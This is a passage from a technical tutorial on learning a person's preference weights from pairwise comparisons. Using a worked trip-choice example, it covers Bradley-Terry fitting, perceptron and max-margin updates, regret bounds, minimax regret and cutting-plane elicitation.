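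Five answers remain weak evidence. The fitted weights give this set of answers a probability of 6.4%, and coin flips would give it 3.1%.

### Standard errors

The curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum measures how precisely the answers determine the weights. The more steeply the log-likelihood falls on either side, the narrower the range of weights that fit well. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the inverse of the information matrix H, computed at the fitted weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) states the result behind this: as the number of answers grows, the distribution of the estimate approaches a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹.

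For the five trip answers,

H ≈ [0.097, −0.108; −0.108, 0.131]

and the standard errors are 12.2 for cheapness and 10.5 for speed, both larger than the weights themselves. However, the two errors have a correlation of 0.96, so the weights are likely to be too high together or too low together. This leaves the length very uncertain, at 13.1 with a standard error of 15.8, while the ratio of 1.07 has a standard error of about 0.45. Even the ratio could plausibly be on either side of 1. With so few answers, the normal approximation is itself rough.

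The standard error of a utility gap is often more useful than that of a weight. For two plans with feature difference Δ, the gap's standard error is √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ). The estimated gap between trips B and C is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.69, so the answers hardly distinguish them.

Each answer contributes p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ to H, and a larger contribution means a more informative answer. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so a query with an obvious answer adds little. A query between two nearly identical plans also adds little, because Δ is close to zero. When the data are separable and there is no penalty, every p approaches 1 and H shrinks towards zero, so very large weights with even larger standard errors are a typical sign of separation.

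Zhu and colleagues also prove an error bound for a limited number of answers. With m features and n answers, the typical error in the utility gaps between the plans people compared is at most roughly proportional to √(m/n). The bound barely limits the error in the weight on a feature that hardly varied in the queries.

A similar bound in Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, contains a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), evaluated at the largest possible gap. This factor is about 7 for a gap of 1.6 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. People answer very one-sided queries the same way almost every time, so we can't tell from their answers whether the gap is 10 or 20. A planner for one person can ignore much of this difficulty because it doesn't need to know the length.

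The choice of a plan must account for uncertainty about plans unlike those in the queries. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four plans in which choosing the best one under the fitted weights has an expected regret of at least 0.1, no matter how many queries the person answers. They recommend a *pessimistic* choice, which ranks plans by a low estimate of their utility. In the same problem, the regret of the pessimistic choice falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

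Suppose a new trip, E, has features (1.0, 0.3). Under the weights from all five answers, E beats B by 0.56, so an ordinary planner would switch to it. But the standard error of this gap is 2.64. A cautious planner that compares every trip with B and subtracts one standard error would score E at −2.08 and stay with B. Staying is the right choice for a traveller whose true relative weights are (0.4, 0.6), since E is worth 0.58 and B 0.64.

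All of these formulas assume that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if they don't, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to their real choice probabilities, on average over the pairs they compared. In that case, two sets of queries can lead to different weights for the same person, even with unlimited answers.

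### "No preference" answers

The basic model has no place for a traveller who likes two trips equally. Guo and Sanner add one. If g is the utility of the first plan minus that of the second, then

P(no preference) = exp(−β|g|)

P(first plan) = (1 − exp(−β|g|)) / (1 + exp(−αg))

A person is always indifferent when the gap is zero, and indifference becomes less likely as the gap grows. A larger β makes indifference rarer. A person who does have a preference chooses between the plans according to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For a traveller with weights (4, 6), and with α and β both 1, the gap between B and C is 0.4. The traveller has no preference 67% of the time, chooses B 20% of the time and chooses C 13% of the time. Between B and A, the gap is 1.6, and the traveller has no preference 20% of the time, chooses B 66% of the time and chooses A 13% of the time.

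Guo and Sanner used these formulas to simulate users, but their learning program followed a simpler rule, in which a person is indifferent whenever the gap is below a fixed threshold. They chose this mismatch to test whether the program could learn from users who didn't fit its assumptions.

Fitting weights with the richer model is harder because the log-likelihood is no longer concave. An answer of "no preference" adds −β|w · Δ|, which is concave and pulls the gap towards zero. But a definite preference has zero probability when w · Δ is exactly zero, so the log-likelihood drops to minus infinity there and rises again on both sides. The algorithm therefore can't start from zero weights, and if it starts with w · Δ on the wrong side of zero, it may stay there.

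*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data* (2022) lists other extensions for ties, including one Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. Davidson's model gives a tie the probability ν / (exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) + ν), where ν controls how common ties are. For a fixed ν, the log-likelihood remains concave in the weights, which makes this the easier model to fit.

Defresne and colleagues also let their simulated users express indifference, but their program discards the answer and shows a new pair. This keeps the fitting simple but loses some information. For example, B is 0.2 faster than C but 0.2 more expensive, so a traveller who can't choose between them probably gives speed and cheapness about equal weight.

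### Refitting or updating after each answer

After each new answer, a program can refit the weights to all the answers so far, or it can take a single gradient step for the new answer and then forget it:

w ← w + η(1 − p)Δ

Here η is the step size. Chess players know this rule as the Elo rating system, which changes two players' ratings more when the result of their game is a surprise. The rule needs almost no computation, and with a constant step size it can track changes in a person's preferences. But the fitted weights depend on the starting weights and the order of the answers.

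For example, one pass through the four trip answers in their original order, with a step size of 1, moves the weights from (0, 0) to (−0.31, 0.52), which contradicts the preference for B over D. If the weights start at (1, 1), the same pass ends at (0.69, 1.50), which agrees with all four answers.

Defresne and colleagues compared learning with and without refitting on simulated users, tuning the step size separately for each. Refitting reduced the number of queries needed to get below 10% regret from 70 to 50 on the PC configuration problem and from 24 to 20 on the ten-stop routing problem. It also reduced average regret, from 4.9% to 2.2% on the first problem and from 0.6% to 0.5% on the second. With an older method of choosing queries, refitting again reached 10% regret sooner on both problems, but it slightly increased average regret on the configuration problem, from 8.2% to 8.6%.

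Each time their program refits the weights, it starts again from the initial weights, which are random with a mean of 1, and stops after four passes over the answers, whether or not the gradient has reached zero. Stopping there keeps the weights finite without a penalty, even when the answers are separable. The number of passes, the step size and the starting weights together regularize the fit in place of λ, so changing any of them can change the estimate.

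The time spent refitting matters only with a lot of data. Li and colleagues calculate that the total time for refitting after every answer grows slightly faster than the square of the number of answers. Their alternative processes each answer once, keeping only the current weights and a matrix that summarises the curvature from earlier answers. This helps with the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a language model's reward model. For one person answering a few dozen queries, refitting is fast enough. On routes with 20 stops, Defresne and colleagues took under a second to refit 25 weight vectors after each answer.

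## Fitting weights with perceptron updates and margins

A gradient step on the Bradley-Terry likelihood adds η(1 − p)Δ to the weights, so a surprising answer moves them further than an expected one. The perceptron is an older learning rule that adds the same feature difference without computing a probability. Defresne and colleagues write both updates in one form:

w ← w + η · a · Δ

Here η is the step size, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the rule. The *preference perceptron* sets a to 1 after every answer. The *structured perceptron*, which Michael Collins published in 2002 for language processing, sets a to 1 if the current weights ranked the pair wrongly and to 0 if they ranked it correctly. A Bradley-Terry step sets a to the predicted chance of the opposite answer.

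| Predicted gap, w · Δ | Preference perceptron | Structured perceptron | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the weights are close to zero, the Bradley-Terry factor is about 0.5 for every answer, so the rule behaves like a preference perceptron with half the step size. As the weights grow, the factor approaches 0 for answers the weights predict and 1 for answers they don't, so the rule behaves like a structured perceptron.

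The structured perceptron needs a rule for ties. Defresne and colleagues make no update on a tie, which works because they start from random weights. Every pair is tied when w = 0, so their rule would never change the weights from that starting point. The calculations here therefore count a tie as a mistake.

The sign of the update also depends on whether the features measure costs or benefits. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* describes explanations by costs, such as the number of rules used, and searches for the lowest total. Its program therefore updates the weights by adding the rejected plan's features minus the chosen plan's.

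### The rules on the trip data

With η = 1, the preference perceptron adds up the traveller's four feature differences. Starting from zero, its weights are (−0.5, 0.6) after the first answer, then (−0.8, 1.0), (−1.0, 1.2) and finally (−0.7, 1.1). With these final weights, B's utility minus D's is −0.32, so they mispredict the fourth answer, and the planner would choose D.

A second pass through the answers doesn't help, because it ends at (−1.4, 2.2), which ranks the trips the same way. The preference perceptron is gradient ascent on the total predicted gap, Σ w · Δ, and lengthening the weight vector always increases this total, so the updates never stop.

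The structured perceptron does stop, because it ignores answers that the weights already predict:

| Pass | Answers that change the weights | Weights after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B over A, B over D | (−0.2, 0.5) |
| 2 | B over D | (0.1, 0.4) |
| 3 | B over D | (0.4, 0.3) |
| 4 | B over A, B over D | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 5 | B over D | (0.5, 0.7) |
| 6 | none | (0.5, 0.7) |

The final weights agree with all four answers and make B the best trip. Five of the seven updates come from the answer B over D, which the other answers outweighed in the preference perceptron.

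By a classical theorem, if some weights rank every pair correctly, this process ends after at most (L/γ)² updates. Here L is the length of the longest feature difference, and γ is the smallest gap that the best weight vector of length 1 leaves between a chosen and a rejected plan. For the trips, L is 0.78 and γ is 0.069, so the limit is 129 updates. If the answers conflict, the structured perceptron keeps changing its weights, so the final weights depend on when the program stops.

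When either perceptron starts from zero weights, the step size η only changes the length of the weight vector, so it doesn't affect which plans the weights favor. From other starting points, the step size matters. For example, if the preference perceptron starts at (1, 1), one pass with η = 1 ends at (0.3, 2.1), which contradicts the preference for B over D. With η = 0.1, it ends at (0.93, 1.11), which agrees with all four answers.

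Some learners compute a new step size for each answer. A *passive-aggressive* update makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the latest answer, often by a set margin. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.7) and the traveller picks A over B by accident. Making A and B tie takes a step of 0.28, which moves the weights to (0.64, 0.53) and puts C first. A perceptron update with η = 0.1 moves them only to (0.55, 0.64), and B stays first. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) reports an experiment with noisy feedback in which the classic perceptron did best and the passive-aggressive learners did relatively poorly, because they corrected fully for the most recent error.

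### A bound on average regret

The strongest theoretical result for the preference perceptron concerns coactive learning, in which the learner shows the plan that scores highest under its current weights and the person returns a better one. The returned plan can't score higher than the shown plan under those weights, so every round is a mistake or a tie unless the person returns the same plan. The preference perceptron and the structured perceptron therefore make identical updates in this setting.

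Suppose the traveller's true weights are (0.4, 0.6) and the traveller always returns B, the best trip. The learner starts from zero and shows A whenever A is tied for first. It shows A, D, D, D, A, D and D, and then B in every later round. The seven corrections are the same as in the table above and lead to the same weights, (0.5, 0.7). Each round showing A adds 0.16 to the regret and each round showing D adds 0.06, so the total regret reaches 0.62 and stays there.

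Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, proved a bound that holds for any set of plans. With w* for the true weights and ‖w*‖ for their length, the average regret over T rounds is at most

Σξₜ / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

R is the length of the longest feature vector of any plan, while α and ξₜ describe the quality of the feedback. Suppose the learner shows D, whose regret is 0.06, and the traveller returns C, which is better than D by 0.02, a third of the possible improvement. If the traveller makes at least this share of the possible improvement in every round, α is 1/3 and every ξₜ is zero. In rounds where the traveller does worse, the slack ξₜ is the shortfall. If the traveller returned A instead, which is worse than D by 0.10, ξₜ would be 0.12, the difference between the required improvement of 0.02 and the actual change of −0.10.

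The proof compares how fast the weight vector grows with how fast it turns towards w*.

1. Let Δₜ be the features of the returned plan minus those of the plan shown. After the update, the squared length of the weights is ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ · Δₜ + ‖Δₜ‖².
2. The middle term is zero or negative, because the plan shown had the highest score under wₜ. The last term is at most 4R², since the difference between two vectors of length R can't be longer than 2R.
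3. Starting from zero, the squared length after T rounds is therefore at most 4R²T, and the length is at most 2R√T.
4. The final weights are the sum of all the Δₜ. Their product with w* is therefore the sum of all the true improvements, w* · Δₜ.
5. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The sum of the improvements is therefore at most 2R√T‖w*‖.
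6. By the definition of α and ξₜ, each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus ξₜ. So α times the total regret is at most 2R√T‖w*‖ + Σξₜ. Dividing by αT gives the bound.

The learner doesn't need to know α or ξₜ, which appear only in the analysis. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that the same bound holds for the expected regret if the person's improvements are large enough on average, even if the person doesn't improve the plan every time. In their simulations with error-free feedback, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 raised regret by much less than a factor of ten, because the simulated users often returned something better than the minimum α requires.

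The second step of the proof shows why the person has to improve on the learner's best plan. Suppose a program repeatedly asks only about A and B, and the traveller always answers correctly. The preference perceptron adds (−0.5, 0.6) each time, so after T answers the length of the weight vector is 0.78T. This length grows in proportion to T instead of √T, so the argument fails. The regret of the planner's choice doesn't fall either, because D scores highest under these weights however many times the traveller answers. In coactive learning, the program would have shown D after the first answer, and the traveller would have corrected it.

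Finding the learner's best plan can be difficult when the set of plans is large. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the preference perceptron to robot arms, which have too many possible movements to search completely. The program ranked a sample of movements, and users either picked a better movement from the ranking or corrected one point of the top movement by hand. When the program instead offered five random movements, it still learned but needed more feedback. Five students who trained a robot on ten grocery checkout tasks took an average of 5.5 minutes per task and rated the resulting movements 3.8 out of 5.

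The learner in the example needed seven rounds, which is too few for the bound to be useful. No trip has a regret above 0.16, so the bound is informative only once it falls below that. For the trips, 2R‖w*‖ is 1.33, so this doesn't happen until round 70, even if the traveller returns the best trip every time. With α = 1/3, it takes 622 rounds.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, but their hard case introduces a new feature in every round, so nothing the learner has seen helps with the next plan. Researchers have since found better rates for a fixed number of features, m, when the person always returns the truly best plan. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) gives a method whose total regret is at most proportional to m, regardless of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls in proportion to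 1/T. The method calls the planner once per round.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers the growth in total regret from m to √m and shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The result is mainly of theoretical interest so far. The proven limit is about two million times √m, on a scale where one round's regret is at most 2. With five features, total regret could not exceed that limit in the first two million rounds anyway. The algorithm may also take impractically long to run.

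These results don't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons, because a person who compares two plans rarely identifies the best of all feasible plans. According to Sakaue, the method with regret proportional to m also allows feedback that is merely as good as the plan shown, but then it bounds regret relative to the returned plans. If the person returns only slight improvements, the learner can match them and still be far from the best plan.

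### Choices among plans the program selects

In many applications, people can't easily construct a better plan. A traveller can reject a ten-city tour but may not know which other tours are feasible. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, therefore have the program generate all the options and the person choose among them. Their algorithm, the *Choice Perceptron*, shows k plans and defines the feature difference as

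Δ = features of the chosen plan − average features of the rejected plans

It then adds ηΔ to the weights. With two plans, this is the preference perceptron update. If the traveller sees A, B and C and chooses B, the average of A and C is (0.75, 0.4), so Δ is (−0.35, 0.4).

The analysis assumes a *reasonable* user, who can make mistakes but is at least as likely to choose a better plan as a worse one. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this assumption. If two plans differ by g in true utility and the user picks the better one with probability p, the update changes w* · w by η[pg − (1 − p)g] = η(2p − 1)g on average. This is never negative when p is at least one half, so on average the answers don't turn the weights away from the true ones. Dragone and colleagues prove the same result for larger sets of plans.

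Their bound on the expected average regret is

‖w*‖√(2β/η + 4R²) / (α√T) + 2R‖w*‖M / T

α compares the average improvement from an answer with the regret of the worst plan shown. M is the number of rounds in which the expected improvement is zero, for example when the person likes all the plans equally. The new quantity, β, is an upper bound on the average of wₜ · Δₜ. This average is positive when people choose plans that already score higher under the current weights.

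In coactive learning, wₜ · Δₜ is never positive, so β can be zero and the square root reduces to 2R, as before. If a program keeps asking about A and B, β grows in proportion to T and the bound stops falling. Dragone and colleagues try to keep β small by showing plans with nearly equal estimated utility. Their theorem guarantees low regret only for programs that choose queries well.

The bound also uses a lenient definition of regret, which counts only the best plan shown in each query. A program that asks about A and B forever has no regret under this definition, because B is always one of the options. Its weights would still lead a planner to D. The paper's queries always include the plan with the highest estimated utility, so the measure is less misleading in practice than in this example.

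In their experiments, Dragone and colleagues chose a new step size after each answer from the third onwards. They picked it from seven values between 0.1 and 10 by cross-validation, fitting on some of the answers and testing on the rest. They found that this worked well, although the theorem assumes a constant step size.

### Learning with a margin

The structured perceptron stops at the first weights that agree with every answer, even if they only just agree. Its final weights for the trips, rescaled to sum to one, are (0.42, 0.58), and they put B ahead of C by only 0.03. *Max-margin learning* instead looks for the weights that satisfy all the answers by as much as possible. It maximises a margin μ subject to

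w · Δ ≥ μ for every answer

The program has to limit the size of the weights, because multiplying them by ten would also multiply the margin by ten. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the solution for the trips is (0.375, 0.625), with a margin of 0.05, the amount by which B beats both C and D. The ratio of the weights is 5/3, which the Bradley-Terry fit also approaches as its penalty shrinks.

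Only the two comparisons with the smallest gaps determine this solution. B beats A by 0.19 and C beats A by 0.14, which are wider gaps, so removing both of those answers would leave the weights unchanged. This can be a weakness, because people are most likely to get the comparisons with the smallest gaps wrong.

If the answers conflict, no weights satisfy all the constraints with a positive margin. Max-margin learners therefore give each answer a *slack variable*, ε, and relax the constraint to w · Δ ≥ μ − ε. They then maximise μ minus a penalty on the total slack. (These slacks measure how badly the learned weights fit each answer, while ξ in the coactive bound measures how far the person's feedback falls short.)

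Suppose the traveller adds the conflicting answer from the previous section, A over C. If the objective penalizes a unit of slack at least as much as it rewards a unit of margin, the best margin is zero and the weights are (0.545, 0.455). These weights contradict two answers, B over C and A over C, by 0.018 each, for a total slack of 0.036. Equal weights would contradict only A over C, but by 0.05. The program returns (0.545, 0.455) because the penalty depends on the size of the errors, not their number. With these weights, C becomes the best trip. Under the Bradley-Terry fit to the same five answers, B was best, which is right for a traveller whose true weights are (0.4, 0.6). That traveller would lose 0.04 in utility by taking C.

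Teso and colleagues extend max-margin learning to several weight vectors at once. Their program, SetMargin, solves one optimisation problem for k weight vectors and k plans, where k is usually 2. It maximises

μ − α(total slack) − β(total size of the weights) + γ(total utility of the plans)

The numbers α, β and γ set the importance of each term and are unrelated to the α and β of the regret bounds. Each weight vector has to satisfy the person's answers by the margin μ, apart from slack. Each plan also has to beat the others by μ under its own weight vector, so the method finds different plans that suit different explanations of the answers so far. It shows these plans to the person as the next query. After the last answer, it solves the problem again with k = 1 to get one weight vector and a recommendation.

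SetMargin can also use an answer of "no preference". If a person likes two plans equally, the slack must be at least as large as the utility gap between them in either direction, so the program penalizes large gaps.

The penalty is the sum of the weights, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero, whereas a penalty on their squares would mostly make them smaller. Penalizing the sum therefore suits people who care about only a few features. When Teso and colleagues set 80% of their simulated users' weights to zero, SetMargin needed fewer queries than three Bayesian methods to find the best plan. When all features mattered, it did about as well as those methods in a fraction of the time. Its main restriction is that features have to be yes-or-no attributes or weighted sums of them, such as price.

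The Choice Perceptron doesn't have this restriction. Dragone and colleagues compared it with SetMargin on PC configuration, with 20 simulated users per setting. When the users' weights came from a uniform distribution, the Choice Perceptron had lower regret throughout. When they came from a normal distribution, SetMargin caught up after about 80 rounds of pairwise queries but needed much more computing time.

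Two other comparisons with max-margin methods also favour the perceptron, but neither is quite fair. Jain and colleagues tested a method that treats every returned movement as the best possible one and requires it to beat all others by a margin. On a scale where 1 means that the program's top movement has the highest expert rating, this method scored 0.45 on grocery tasks and 0.54 on household tasks, compared with 0.89 and 0.85 for the preference perceptron. The users had only returned improvements, so treating each one as the best possible movement produced contradictory constraints and lowered the method's scores. A max-margin learner that uses only the pairs avoids that mistake.

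Shivaswamy and Joachims did use pairs. On search rankings with noisy feedback, their perceptron had lower regret than a max-margin ranker over most of the experiment and took 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the ranker. But to save time, they retrained the ranker only when the number of examples had grown by 10%, while the perceptron learned from every round.

### Comparing the update rules

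Defresne and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the rules, in the same experiment that tested refitting on the PC configuration and ten-stop routing tasks. Each of 20 simulated users answered 100 queries per task. The researchers tested every update rule with two ways of choosing queries. The Choice Perceptron's method pairs the plan that has the highest estimated utility with a different plan. Their own method picks from a pool of 10,000 ready-made plans. The table shows average regret as a percentage of the best plan's utility.

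| Update rule | PC, Choice Perceptron queries | PC, pool queries | Route, Choice Perceptron queries | Route, pool queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Structured perceptron | 14.6 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, one step per answer | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, refitted to all answers | 8.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The Bradley-Terry rules did best in three of the four columns. In the fourth, PC configuration with the Choice Perceptron's queries, the preference perceptron had lower regret than either likelihood fit. The standard errors are 0.5 to 0.6 points, so this difference is probably not due to chance, but the preference perceptron wasn't best on every measure. The final plan was as good as the user's true best for 55% of users with the preference perceptron, 65% with single Bradley-Terry steps and 50% with refitting. Refitting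 brought average regret below 10% slightly sooner, after 47 queries instead of 51.

The Choice Perceptron's queries always include the learner's best plan, which makes them similar to coactive learning, the setting where the preference perceptron's guarantee holds. The structured perceptron makes no update when the user confirms that the learner's best plan is the better of the two. Learning only from disagreement may explain why it never brought average regret below 10% on either task with these queries.

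Only the Bradley-Terry learner refitted its weights to all the answers, so its refitted results aren't a fair comparison with the perceptrons. When each rule takes only one step per answer, Bradley-Terry still beats the preference perceptron in three of the four columns and the structured perceptron in all four. But the structured perceptron might have gained the most from repeated passes. On the trip data, its weights after one pass, (−0.2, 0.5), still contradict the preference for B over D, and it needed five passes to correct this.

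Defresne and colleagues also compared complete systems on the PC task, each with its own way of choosing queries. The refitted Bradley-Terry learner reached a regret of 2.2% in 4 seconds of computing, SetMargin reached 4.9% in 348 seconds, and the Choice Perceptron reached 6.6% in 64 seconds. The researchers left out the Choice Perceptron's step-size tuning to make the comparison more equal, so the original algorithm might have done better.

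The simulation also favours the likelihood fit, because the simulated users answered according to a Bradley-Terry model with an option for no preference, which is almost exactly the process the fit assumes. The users in the routing task were also unusually alike. Their weights came from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to one, with a concentration parameter of 100. If this value applies to each of the five features, as is usual, most of the weights lie within 0.02 of 0.2, and nearly all of these users gave the features almost equal importance. The low regrets in the routing columns may therefore not carry over to a dispatcher who cares mainly about fuel.

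The experiment therefore doesn't show which rule works best for people whose errors follow another pattern. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* comes closer to real conditions because it uses a 10% chance of a wrong answer regardless of the utility gap and includes 30 human participants. But it uses a perceptron update throughout, so it doesn't compare the rules either.

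## Keeping every weight vector that remains possible

Bradley-Terry, perceptron and max-margin learners usually return a single weight vector, even when many others fit the answers equally well. A program can instead keep the *consistent weights*, meaning the weight vectors that agree with every answer so far, and check whether they all lead to the same plan.

If the traveller's weights are non-negative and sum to one, the speed weight can be anything from 0 to 1 before the first query. Each answer then sets a limit on it:

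| Answer | Limit on the speed weight | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | above 0.455 | 0.455 to 1 |
| C beats A | above 0.429 | 0.455 to 1 |
| B beats C | above 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| B beats D | below 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |

The second answer rules out no weights, because the first already implied it. The final range corresponds to the earlier speed-to-cheapness ratios between 1 and 3. B is the best trip for every weight vector in that range, so we can choose B without knowing the exact weights.

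With three features, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. With more features, the cut is a plane. The two plans tie for weights on the cut, where w · Δ = 0, and the answer determines which side the program keeps. The remaining region never has holes or dents, because any mixture of two consistent weight vectors is also consistent. This makes it easy to check whether one plan is best under all the remaining weights. For each rival, a linear program finds the consistent weights that favour the rival most. If no rival wins even under those weights, the plan is best.

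### Minimax regret

Suppose a new trip, E, becomes available with features (0.7, 0.55). (An earlier example used the same letter for a different trip.) E is better than B if the speed weight is below 0.545 and worse if it is above, so the traveller's four answers no longer settle the choice. They do limit how much the traveller can lose:

| Trip | Utility at speed weight 0.5 | Utility at speed weight 0.75 | Maximum regret |
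|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.125 |
| E | 0.625 | 0.5875 | 0.1125 |

The *maximum regret* of a plan x is the most utility the person could lose by getting x:

MR(x) = max (w · y − w · x)

The maximum is over all consistent weights w and all available plans y. For B, the worst case is a speed weight of 0.5, where E is better by 0.025. For E, it is a speed weight of 0.75, where B and D are both better by 0.1125. The program only has to check the two ends of the range, because the largest regret always occurs at a corner of the region.

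*Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret of any available plan. Here it is 0.025, and a planner that follows this criterion chooses B. Usually, as *RIGA* (2023) describes, the program keeps asking questions until the minimax regret falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, it can stop and recommend B, but with a tolerance of zero, it needs to ask one more question, whether the traveller prefers B or E. The plan the traveller prefers is then best for all the remaining weights.

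The criterion measures only a plan's worst case, not how many of the consistent weights favour it. C has a lower maximum regret than E, although E is the best trip for 18% of the remaining range and C is never the best. On the other hand, the criterion requires no assumption about which weights are likely.

The table lists every trip, but plans that combine many parts can be too numerous to list. For such problems, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, assume that utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a few features. This made the calculation fast enough to run while a user waited, and several of their methods for choosing what to ask reduced minimax regret with few questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) adds that it can be reasonable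 to stop before reaching the tolerance, because further questions may be more trouble than they are worth.

### Cutting through the middle

A bound on regret applies only to the plans used to calculate it. B's maximum regret was zero until E appeared. A program that will reuse the weights on new problems therefore has to keep shrinking the region of possible weights, even after it has settled the current decision.

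*Cutting-plane methods* choose a point near the middle of the region of possible weight vectors and construct two plans that have equal utility under those weights. Whichever plan the person prefers, the answer rules out the weight vectors on one side of a cut through that point. The cut is made near the middle because one near the edge could leave the region almost unchanged.

There are several ways to define the middle. The *polyhedral method*, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed for market research in the early 2000s, uses the *analytic centre*. So do Zilberstein and colleagues, for whom it is the point that minimises

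Φ(w) = −Σ log wⱼ − Σ log(w · Δᵢ)

The first sum covers the features and the second covers the answers. Each term grows without limit as w approaches the boundary it represents, so the minimum lies away from every boundary. Newton's method finds this minimum quickly.

For the four trip answers, the analytic centre has a speed weight of 0.673, above the range's midpoint of 0.625. The preferences for B and C over A no longer limit the range, but their terms in Φ still push the centre upwards. Without those two answers, the centre would be at 0.617. A cut at 0.673 leaves either 69% or 31% of the range, so cutting through the analytic centre doesn't always halve the region.

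With more than two features, many planes pass through the centre, and the program must choose one. The polyhedral method draws an ellipsoid around the region and cuts roughly across its longest axis. Zilberstein and colleagues choose the direction in which Φ curves least, which is usually where the region is widest. They then move a short distance from the centre both ways along that direction to get two hypothetical plans. With the settings from their human study, their formula gives the traveller two trips with features of about (0.30, 0.95) and (0.57, 0.82). These trips may not be available, but the traveller can still compare them.

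Wei and colleagues point out that no one has proved that the polyhedral method's regions always shrink to a single point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the region long and thin. Their method finds the smallest ball that contains the region and asks a round of questions whose cuts are all perpendicular. With six features whose weights sum to one, a round has five questions. Five perpendicular planes through the centre of a ball divide it into 32 wedges, each of which fits inside a ball 89% as wide. The region is therefore certain to keep shrinking, although at this rate it would take 35 questions to halve the ball's width. A real region seldom fills its ball and can shrink much faster. In their experiments with linear utilities, the method converged about as fast as the polyhedral method.

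The program can measure the progress of any cutting-plane method by the region's diameter, which is the distance between the two consistent weight vectors that are furthest apart. If the diameter is at most ε, any weights in the region are within ε of the true ones. For the traveller, the diameter is the distance between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75), or 0.35. This is about seven times the 0.05 that Zilberstein and colleagues aimed for, even though the traveller's answers had already determined which of the original trips to choose.

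These methods need some tolerance for mistakes, because one wrong answer can remove the true weights or leave no consistent weights. Teso and colleagues call this sensitivity to mistakes the main limitation of regret-based elicitation. Zilberstein and colleagues relax each condition from w · Δ ≥ 0 to w · Δ ≥ −δ. The true weights then stay in the region as long as people make mistakes only when comparing plans whose utilities differ by at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the traveller's speed weight can range from 0.475 to 0.775, and B's maximum regret among the original four trips rises from 0 to 0.01.

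The same tolerance lets the program use an answer of "no preference", which means the utility gap is at most δ in either direction. If the traveller had no preference between B and C, the speed weight would have to be between 0.475 and 0.525. That one answer would narrow the range more than all four of the traveller's actual answers did.

### Sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues' cutting-plane method has no predetermined limit on how many questions it needs to reach a given accuracy, so they combined it with *iterative sieving*. This algorithm, from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), finds the best item in a large set by comparing pairs.

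Sieving searches for a plan, but it can also reveal the person's weights if the set consists of all hypothetical plans with non-negative features whose squares sum to one. The plan with the highest utility in this set has features in the same proportions as the weights. For a traveller with weights of (0.4, 0.6), that plan is the trip (0.55, 0.83).

The algorithm asks the person to sort a small random sample of plans and uses the order to rule out plans the person hasn't seen. For example, the preference for B over C shows that the traveller would give up 0.2 of cheapness for 0.2 of speed. If utility is linear, the traveller would also give up 0.5 of cheapness for 0.5 of speed. Choosing B over A is an even better exchange, because it gives up 0.5 of cheapness for 0.6 of speed. A program that had asked about B and C first could have ruled out A without asking about it.

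With a large enough sample, each round eliminates at least half of the remaining plans on average. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* shows that a modest number of comparisons is enough even for some NP-hard problems. No fast algorithm is known for these problems, so the computer may still need a very long time to work out what follows from the person's answers.

The hybrid algorithm works as follows:

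1. Ask up to 30 cutting-plane questions, and stop if the region becomes small enough.
2. Otherwise, make a list of hypothetical plans so dense that one of them lies close to every possible set of weights. With six features and a target of 0.05, the list has millions of entries.
3. Make the plan closest to the analytic centre the leader. Remove every plan that can't beat it under any consistent weights.
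4. Draw a small random sample of the remaining plans, add the leader, and ask the person to sort them through pairwise comparisons. The top plan becomes the new leader.
5. Remove every plan that can't beat the leader, given this order and the earlier answers.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until only a few plans are left, and find the best of them by direct comparison.

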